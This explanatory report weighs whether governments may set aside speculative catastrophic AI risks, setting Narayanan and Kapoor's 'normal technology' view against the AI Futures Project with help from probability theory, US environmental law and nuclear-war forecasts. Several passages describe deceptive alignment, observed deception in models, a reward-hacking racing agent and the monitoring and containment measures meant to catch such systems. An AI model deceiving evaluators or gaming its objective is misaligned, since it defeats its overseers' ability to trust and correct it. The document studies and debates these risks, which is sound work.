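# Can speculative catastrophic risks be set aside, and what changes when they are given a probability?

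## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about whether a government may set aside a catastrophic risk because it is speculative. A speculative catastrophic risk is a danger that has never come about, that nobody can test directly, and that would kill or harm people on a very large scale if it were real. Governments have to decide what to do about such dangers before anyone knows whether they exist. Preparing costs money and sometimes restricts freedom, and it achieves little if the danger is imaginary. Failing to prepare does no harm unless the danger is real, in which case the harm could be very great.

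In the autumn of 2026 two heads of government took opposite positions on whether catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence can be set aside. In September President Trump told a technology conference that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). American lawmakers, the European Union and staff at AI laboratories had spent the previous week calling for limits (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction, and asked other nations to agree that humans must always keep control (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He acted despite the uncertainty expressed in a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, the British government's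 own testing body. In the passage he read to a committee of MPs, the institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

A written exchange in 2025 addressed the question directly. On one side were Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). That April they published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, expected its effects to unfold over decades, and argued that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. In passing, they defined speculative risks as those whose true value may be zero, where research or observation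 could settle whether it is.

The other side is the AI Futures Project, a California research group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo (Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird*, 2025). He founded it after breaking with OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). Two weeks before the Princeton essay came out, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within about two years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, followed within five months and disputed six of their theses. One was that policymakers can identify a category of speculative risk and give it low priority. The group replied that the category is incoherent, and that neglecting it would be dangerous even if it were coherent. It also admitted that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommended neglect, and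 that it was inferring that recommendation from their text.

The direct exchange stopped there. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point.

This report uses misalignment as its test case, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user although no person means harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay covered misalignment, accidents, arms races and misuse, and they judged catastrophic misalignment to be by far the most speculative of these risks. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They found bold claims that often lacked support, and no agreement on whether AI could escape human control.

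Misalignment already happens on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They also grant that researchers have seen some deception in leading models. By November 2025 the two sides agreed on much of this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss, and that people should not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They disagreed about what happens later. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect every safeguard other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to keep helping. The dispute is therefore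 over whether a fault that everyone can already observe could grow into a disaster, which is a more tractable question than whether to fear a danger with no visible trace.

A government cannot prepare for every risk at once, because a policy that reduces one risk can increase another. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would also concentrate power and make ordinary harms worse. Making AI widely available has the opposite effects.

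### Four meanings of "speculative"

People who call a danger speculative may have any of four things in mind, and it is easy to prove one and conclude another.

People who call a risk speculative may mean that it is improbable. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million. The risk is speculative only in this sense, because such an impact has happened before, physicists understand how it kills, and astronomers can track candidate asteroids long in advance.

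They may mean that it is unprecedented. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in August 1939, nobody had built one. But physicists already knew of a mechanism, because chemists in Berlin had split uranium the previous December. Roosevelt could infer almost nothing about the odds of a first bomb from the absence of earlier ones.

Six years before the letter, even the mechanism was unknown. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, recalls that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of drawing power from the atom "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, though he did not yet know of an element that would sustain one. A danger can also have ample precedent but no known mechanism. Cholera killed tens of thousands of people in Britain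 in the 1840s while doctors were still arguing about how it spread.

In the remaining sense, a risk is speculative because nobody can test the danger in advance. No government can stage a nuclear war to find out how many people would survive it. Yet the mechanism is familiar, and forecasters do not treat the event as remote. According to the AI Futures Project, three quarters of the estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or more. The difficulty is milder for advanced AI, since developers can test the systems they have, though not the ones they have yet to build. The AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

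The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi conflates some of these senses in a recent argument, which Häggström transcribes from a video clip. She observes that nobody can list the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than people, and concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that "we should not be concerned". Häggström notes that this conclusion could mean that the probability is insignificant, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. Neither follows from the lack of a known mechanism without further argument. Häggström adds that the argument relies on nothing about AI except that the technology does not exist yet, so by the same reasoning Roosevelt should have ignored the 1939 letter about the atomic bomb.

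Catastrophic misalignment is certainly unprecedented and at least partly untestable. People disagree about whether it is improbable, and whether it has a known mechanism depends on how detailed a mechanism has to be. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "speculative" matches none of these four senses exactly. It is closest to the sense of having no known mechanism, and it fits badly with untestability, because they call a risk speculative only if research could show whether it is real.

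### What a probability can mean

A car insurer puts the chance of a claim at 5% a year because about five in every hundred similar drivers made a claim each year in the past. This is a frequency probability, and it depends on a reference class, the set of past events from which the insurer estimates. A poker player can calculate a probability without past records. If four of the five cards she has seen are hearts, nine of the 47 cards she has not seen are also hearts, so the chance that the next card gives her a fifth heart is 9/47, or about 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept both counting past cases and calculating from a precise model as grounded ways to reach a probability, but they think neither is available for AI catastrophe.

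Forecasters instead offer subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not it comes from data. Philosophers often explain it through bets. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 30% regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Because a subjective probability requires no reference class, people can assign one to something that has never happened, and two careful people can arrive at very different numbers without either having miscounted.

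The source of a probability is a separate question from what would remove the uncertainty. Someone who has tossed a coin and covered it with a hand faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and can remove it by lifting the hand. Before the toss, the uncertainty is stochastic because the process that determines the result has not finished, so examining the coin more closely will not help.

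Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference with an asteroid and a war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. If nobody intervened, its path either met the Earth or did not, so the true figure was 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected imprecise measurement, and further measurement resolved the uncertainty. On their account, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly in the position of the person about to toss the coin, because the number reflects how the future will unfold and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

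These two distinctions are independent. The uncertainty about YR4 was epistemic, but its probability came from a precise model of orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the uncertainty about nuclear war as largely stochastic, yet estimates of its probability depend heavily on judgement. Uncertainty that research could remove therefore differs from a probability without foundations, though Narayanan and Kapoor hold that catastrophic misalignment involves both.

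The economist Frank Knight (no connection with the institute that published their essay) drew an older distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, either by calculation or by counting cases. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows that a fairly constant share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory faces what Knight called uncertainty. Knight accepted that the manufacturer forms an estimate and acts on it, but nobody can group the decision with enough similar ones to measure the chance of being wrong.

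Knight would call a danger with no reference class and no precise model an uncertainty rather than a risk. Defenders of subjective probability answer that anyone who must choose will act as though some probability were right, and might as well state it. In their view, Knight's uncertainty is just probability based on little evidence. The dispute about AI forecasts is largely the same one.

### Expected value

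Those who do put a number on a danger usually want it for a calculation of expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a family owns a house worth $300,000, and fire destroys one such house in a thousand each year. The expected loss is

0.001 × $300,000 + 0.999 × $0 = $300 a year.

An insurer with staff to pay might charge $360, so the family would lose $60 a year on average by insuring. Most families insure anyway, and they are right to, because losing nearly everything hurts far more than paying a thousand small premiums. Economists allow for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to a person. If the family's only other wealth is $30,000 in savings, and every doubling of its wealth adds the same amount of utility, it should be willing to pay up to about $790 for the policy.

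Policymakers can use the same procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject it for AI, explain that an outcome with utility U and a probability of 10% counts as 0.1 × U. The policymaker adds up these terms for each option and chooses the option with the best total. A probability of 0.001 gives the same result whether it comes from fire records or a hunch. A large enough loss can also make up for a low probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300 million counts as much as a certain loss of $300,000, and if the possible loss is human extinction, even a very small probability can dominate the sum.

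### Where the two sides part

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether speculative risks form a coherent class, that is, whether catastrophic misalignment differs in kind from a danger such as nuclear war or is only harder to judge. They also disagree about whether governments should wait for research before imposing restrictions. If research could show that the danger is unreal, a government has a reason to fund that research and hold off on restrictions, but the answer might come too late to be useful.

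Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more, and the two sides draw different conclusions from this about whether policy should use such figures at all. They also want governments to decide by different rules. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and they want governments to avoid restrictions on freedom that people could reasonably reject. The AI Futures Project asks policymakers to use "expert judgment, risk-benefit analysis, and common sense" on these dangers as on any others, and to act on their best guess before they can be certain.

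## The case for treating speculative risks as a separate class

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define a risk as speculative if its true value may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They use this definition to answer an objection they raise themselves, that every risk is speculative because it concerns something that has not happened yet. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk under this definition, but nuclear war is not, because its probability is plainly above zero.

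Under this definition, a risk is speculative only if its probability might be zero. Nobody knows how many people the next influenza pandemic will kill, and research could narrow the range, so that uncertainty is epistemic, like the uncertainty about YR4. But the risk is not speculative, because pandemics have happened many times and the chance of another is certainly not zero. A government that pays for research on a speculative risk may learn that it can forget about the danger altogether, whereas it will still face the risk of nuclear war after paying for research on that.

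Whether a risk is speculative doesn't depend on how probable it is. If astronomers had given YR4 a 60% chance of hitting the Earth, the risk would still have been speculative. A lottery ticket's chance of winning is tiny but not speculative, because everyone knows that it is above zero and no research before the draw will change it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the argument for a probability of catastrophic misalignment above zero relies on assumptions that may be false, and that research can help establish whether those assumptions hold for the AI systems that people are building or planning. They therefore don't need to show that catastrophic misalignment is improbable, and they don't claim that its probability is zero.

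### Why they class catastrophic misalignment as speculative

Unlike a machine that breaks down in an ordinary accident, a misaligned system works as designed, but the design or the command failed to capture what its developers wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would cause a catastrophe only if a very capable system gained power, meaning the ability to change the world around it, and then used that power against human interests. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning those systems with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in alignment techniques, but they think people can control how much power AI systems get.

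Narayanan and Kapoor test the fear against its best-known illustration, the paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible works out that power and resources would help, takes control of the world, and turns everything into paperclips, including the resources that people need to survive. They object that somebody would first have to give consequential decisions to a system with no common sense. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They argue that an over-literal system would fail long before it could do much damage, because organisations only give a system important work after it has proved reliable in less important work. They regard this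 as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, not a matter of luck.

The essay offers evidence that adoption works this way where mistakes have serious consequences. Its authors had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because companies could expose them to harder driving conditions only in stages. Companies that were careless about safety also tended to do badly in the market. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

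One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is awkward for their argument, though. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed very accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions partly reflected the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why safety concerns slow the adoption of complex models. But the tool had passed its tests, and hospitals were already using it when the problem was found. If flawed systems can pass their early trials, then safety depends on people noticing later failures while they are still small.

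Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during evaluation and turns harmful once it has enough power, is a harder case for the argument because such a system would pass the earlier trials on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already look for it when they evaluate powerful models, and they can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. A system that fooled its developers would still have to get past the defences that societies maintain against human attackers, such as computer security and protections for critical infrastructure. An organisation can also monitor what a system does, limit it to the files and tools it needs for its job, and make it stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

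These are good reasons to think that deception is manageable, but several of them are conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the advantage of being able to examine a model depends on its design and on investment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. They likewise say that training an agent to maximise a single score over a long period, the method behind the boat-racing program that circled for points, is especially likely to produce misaligned behaviour. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, and they recommend research on designs that are less prone to the problem. Experiments could support or undermine each of these expectations, as one would expect if the risk is speculative in their sense.

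Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since qualified their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing. These come before anyone can require a system to prove itself in minor jobs. In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had also said that he considered the whole framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The original essay had rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff. The argument about gradual trials relies on that rejection, because organisations need time to notice that a system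 is unreliable before a much more powerful one replaces it.

### When a government may restrict freedom

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is related to John Rawls's idea of public reason. If a government requires a licence to develop powerful AI models, it takes away a freedom that developers had before, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes them a justification. The government cannot appeal to the belief that misaligned AI might destroy humanity, because the argument for that belief relies on assumptions that nobody has established, and a reasonable developer can therefore reject it. It can still fund defences against dangerous AI, since nobody loses a comparable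 freedom.

Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explains why a forecast alone cannot justify a policy. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give reasons, because anyone who distrusts the odds can ignore them, but people can't simply ignore a law. A policymaker who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and can only do that if the forecaster has explained it first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is especially important when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall mainly on certain people. For example, a government that bans developers from releasing models that anyone can download is asking the people and companies who would have benefited to make a sacrifice to guard against a speculative future danger. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic exercise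 or as a guide for private companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of evidence on advocates of restrictions. In the same essay, they give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low. They defend this choice by saying that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates, so those estimates need defending. If people used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine those just as closely.

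Narayanan and Kapoor believe the demand for justification already influences AI politics. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety testing of AI models and made developers legally liable. The campaign over it brought together people sceptical of catastrophic risk. Some opponents were companies with money at stake, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates opposed the bill because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on premises they did not share.

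The case against restrictions rests mostly on the principle of public justification, which does not depend on the difference between an asteroid and a war. If reasonable people rejected the evidence that some form of nuclear research made war more likely, the principle would count against restricting that research too. The definition of speculative risk adds a reason to expect better evidence in the future. If research could show whether catastrophic misalignment is possible, a government that declines to restrict AI now might be able to justify restrictions later.

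But Narayanan and Kapoor think the two camps differ in their worldviews and in how they weigh evidence, and that these differences "are unlikely to be empirically resolved". This fits uneasily with the idea that research could settle the matter. On a strict reading of their principle, a restriction would remain illegitimate as long as some reasonable people doubted the danger, even if the evidence for it had become fairly strong. They could avoid this by saying that evidence can make a doubt unreasonable before everyone has given it up, but they do not say how much evidence that would take.

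### What they want governments to do instead

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject measures that would make sense only if the risk were urgent and serious, above all restrictions on AI development. They say explicitly that they are not advising governments to do nothing. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

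Some of these policies aim to reduce the uncertainty. Governments can fund research, especially on questions that AI safety researchers have neglected. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that very little is known about how criminals and hostile states really use AI. The main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. Governments can also monitor how people use AI and how it fails, which may require new regulation, and they can tell researchers what evidence would help them make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask policymakers to consider how every AI policy would affect the supply of evidence. For example, openly available models may make it easier for outside researchers to study risks, while models that stay on a company's own computers may be easier to monitor in use.

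Their other main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They support early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, duties to report harmful incidents, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical expertise in government. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. They are more tentative about promoting competition and the open release of models, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong about superintelligence. They still recommend both for now, but advise policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

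Narayanan describes resilience as the best defence against catastrophic risks, not merely a substitute for one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, he writes of the world's preparedness, "We have work to do but we're on track." People who consider catastrophic misalignment likely will find that complacent, but he isn't recommending that we ignore the danger. Many of the measures he and Kapoor support would also help against a misaligned AI, because a power grid that can withstand a human attack is also harder for a machine to bring down.

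### Falsifiability and plausibility

Other critics use the word "speculative" to dismiss the danger more completely. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He complained that people who warn of an AI catastrophe do not treat their claim scientifically. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asked. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. In his view, these questions mostly went unanswered, apart from the retort that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

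The complaint draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have disproved it by measuring a different angle. A warning about AI can't be tested this way if misbehavior confirms it and good behavior may mean the system is hiding its intentions. The best reason to take this seriously in politics is that a government that restricts AI because of an untestable warning can't find out that it was wrong, and so has no occasion to lift the restriction.

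It is fair to demand falsifiability of particular arguments. Someone who warns that AI systems will deceive their developers should be able to say which experimental results would make this less likely. But an argument's failure to meet this demand doesn't justify ignoring the danger. Popper used falsifiability to distinguish scientific claims from other claims, and a claim that nobody can yet test may still be true. The claim that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe is also hard to test safely, because refuting it would take a catastrophe.

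Andreessen complains that no observation could show the warning to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative only when observation or research could show whether it is real, so if Andreessen were right that the danger is untestable, it would not be a speculative risk by their definition. He also goes much further than they do in denying the danger. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another investment firm, quotes him as writing that AI "doesn't have goals" and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive". This amounts to saying that the true risk is zero, while Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether it is zero. On policy, he regards developing and spreading AI as a moral obligation, while they want governments to regulate it wherever it has serious consequences.

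The computer scientist Cal Newport's dismissal relies less on the philosophy of science. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He regards the suggestion that AI systems will discover the method themselves as an old science-fiction idea that lets people avoid the technical questions. His view is closer than Andreessen's to treating superintelligence as a speculative risk, since he says that nobody knows whether it is possible. But he also concludes firmly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it, and not knowing whether something is possible does not by itself support a firm conclusion about who can do it.

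Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more academic version of the case in a literature review. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 articles. They kept 81 after removing duplicates and articles that did not focus on the subject, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. Many of the articles defined dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or self-awareness without showing how a machine could acquire either. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, computer chips and political conditions. The articles treated AI as something that would keep improving by itself.

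Bareis and his colleagues conclude that policymakers should not treat these futures as a priority. Politicians and the public have limited attention, and giving it to a hypothetical takeover leaves less for problems such as the power of large technology companies. They worry that such speculation already influences legislation, citing SB 1047, which was meant to cover models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They do not want to ban speculation, which they think can free people from habitual ways of thinking, but they want it to start from the economic and material conditions that AI depends on now.

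Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures and that people can only judge how plausible they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think research can do better, at least for some of the assumptions involved. The review by Bareis and colleagues is also evidence about a body of writing more than about the risk itself. They acknowledge that the two databases do not contain all scientific views, and much technical research on AI safety appears in preprints and on company websites instead of journals. If most of the journal articles argue badly for a danger, that is a stronger reason to distrust the articles than to think the danger is not real.

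### A similar filter in American environmental law

American courts have long had to decide when officials may leave a speculative danger out of their analysis. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. For a nuclear power station, the worst possible effect is an accident that contaminates a whole region. Courts came to accept that an agency need not analyse "remote and speculative" harms, but they have not always meant the same thing by that phrase.

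At first the courts were mainly concerned with probability. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to license a power station without a detailed study of the most severe class of accident, reasoning that an event can be so improbable that it is "almost totally unworthy of consideration". In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), which concerned the storage of used nuclear fuel, the same court held that an agency could ignore the consequences of an accident only if the harm was so remote and speculative that its probability was effectively zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask whether a risk is zero, but they would count doubt about the answer against restrictions, whereas the court's standard required the agency to study the danger if there was doubt.

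An agency also could not always avoid considering a risk by saying that it had no figure for the probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider a terrorist attack on a fuel store at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, partly because it could not quantify the risk. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that this was not a good enough reason.

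In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, issued a rule on missing information (40 CFR 1502.22). If an agency could not get important information and wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to describe the worst case and say how probable it was. Agencies found this burdensome, because somebody could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the council replaced the worst-case requirement. Agencies then had to summarise the existing credible scientific evidence about reasonably foreseeable effects and evaluate those effects by generally accepted scientific methods. These included catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was "not based on pure conjecture", and was "within the rule of reason".

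The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The case was about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, where state officials feared that development could shrink a mule deer herd by more than half. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to prepare a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court held that the act did not require one, and accepted the council's explanation that the old rule had distorted decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

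The 1986 wording stayed almost unchanged through later revisions, but it is no longer in force. In February 2025 the council published a rule rescinding all of its regulations under the act, effective that April. The act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and agencies now follow their own procedures. No government-wide regulation now specifies that those effects include improbable catastrophes.

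While the regulation was in force, whether an agency had to discuss a catastrophic risk depended on the evidence for it, not its probability. If engineers had calculated from the failure rates of pumps and valves that a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year, the agency would have had to discuss the meltdown. It could have left out a disaster that someone claimed had a 10% chance of happening, if the claim was based only on a hunch.

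This filter would not have sorted dangers the way Narayanan and Kapoor do. YR4 was a speculative risk by their definition, but astronomers had excellent evidence for their 2% estimate, so an impact would have passed the test easily. Catastrophic misalignment is a less clear case. Researchers have documented misaligned behaviour and some deception in existing systems, which is credible scientific evidence, but an agency would have had to decide whether the further steps to a catastrophe followed from that evidence or were conjecture. The decision would also have had modest consequences, because the act requires an agency to examine a danger in writing before it approves a project but does not require it to refuse approval. A danger could therefore pass the test without anyone losing a freedom.

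## The case against a separate class

The AI Futures Project objects that the class of speculative risks is incoherent, and that neglecting the class would be dangerous even if it were coherent. Either objection could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Nuclear war as a test case

Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, so the AI Futures Project began by arguing that people who forecast nuclear war are in much the same position as people who forecast an AI catastrophe. Even the middle half of Metaculus estimates for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, a factor of 2.5. The AI Futures Project also mentioned two sets of skilled forecasters who disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war.

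The tenfold dispute began in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, wanted to know whether people should leave major cities. It combined the estimates of eight forecasters and arrived at a 24-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a given Londoner within a month. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, then made his own estimate in a critique written with Rosenberg. Both sides multiplied the probabilities of several steps to reach their estimates.

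| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic and Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London, if they do | 18% | 65% |
| An informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

The final figures differ by a factor of about 15, but the two sides were much closer on the chance of a nuclear war, which Samotsvety put at 0.8% a year and Scoblic at 1.25%. Most of the gap came from their estimates of what would happen after a war began, including how quickly a Londoner who followed the news would leave the city. Two of the Samotsvety forecasters replied that their readers were unusually well prepared to leave, which they said explained a threefold difference. They attributed the rest of the gap to Scoblic's starting estimate,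 which they thought averaged older forecasts badly. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement about nuclear war than the AI Futures Project suggests.

The same posts contain better evidence, which the AI Futures Project did not use. Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave answers from one in ten billion to about one in nine thousand, a more than millionfold range, before the group discarded the highest and lowest. One of the eight, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, said 51 in a million. Scoblic and Rosenberg also quote James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years and believes in probabilistic forecasting, but considers nuclear use "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude". Disagreement persisted after the crisis. According to PAX sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), superforecasters, people with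 a proven record of accurate forecasts, put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1%, well below what subject experts expected.

Forecasts of nuclear war can therefore vary as much as the forecasts of AI catastrophe that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But nuclear forecasters have a better starting point, because they can count the years without a nuclear war. A member of Samotsvety used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* years a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Counting from 1953, he got 1/71, or 1.4% a year, and halved it because he thinks the rule tends to overestimate. For an AI catastrophe, the rule gives about 1.4% if the count starts with the founding of the field in 1956 and about 17% if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers the difference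 one of degree. It adds that no reasonable forecaster would rely on the count alone, since the count would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television and pressed the button.

However, none of this shows that the class is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor define it by whether a risk may be zero, and the forecasters in the London dispute all put the risk above zero, though they disagreed about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say, as the reply claims, that nuclear war can be given a simple objective probability. They mention 10% only as something an analyst might say. The nuclear figures do count against their separate claim that AI forecasts are unusually badly grounded.

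### An observer who knows everything

Another argument from the AI Futures Project does address the definition. The group argues that the true odds of YR4 hitting the Earth were either 0% or 100%, and that a god with complete foreknowledge would likewise give 0% or 100% for nuclear war and for AI catastrophe, because each will either happen or not. People don't yet know facts that could be decisive in these two cases, such as whether Xi Jinping is planning to invade Taiwan or whether future AIs will behave like agents.

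This argument proves too much. The same god would know how a coin was going to land before anyone tossed it, so the argument would also remove the difference between a coin hidden under someone's hand and one not yet tossed. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay to look, because looking can reveal only the hidden coin's result. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition depends on what people can find out by observation or research, and a god's knowledge of the future doesn't affect that.

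A fairer test is to imagine an observer who knows everything about the present but cannot see the future. In early 2025 she would have known the asteroid's exact position and speed, and could have calculated whether it would hit. She would also know every leader's plans and every faulty warning system, but she would still have to guess how people would behave in a crisis that had not begun. The AI Futures Project is right that some of the uncertainty about war comes from missing knowledge, because her estimate of the chance of nuclear war would be much better than anyone's is now. But her estimate would probably still not be 0% or 100%. Similarly, seven months of observing the war in Ukraine changed forecasters' estimates without bringing them closer to certainty. In an October update, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within a year at 1.6%, about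 twice its March figure for a nuclear war between Russia and NATO.

AI is harder to classify. The observer would know how existing models work and whether the deception researchers have seen in them reflects lasting aims, but not what companies will build in 2035 or how much power people will give it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a great deal depends on those decisions. In a debate that Bankless recorded in June 2025, Kokotajlo compared superintelligent AIs to a million aliens, each slightly better than the best humans at everything, whose population doubled every six months. Narayanan answered that "all of that is a choice" and that people don't have to make it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor wrote that human and political decisions make radically different futures possible, "including AI 2027".

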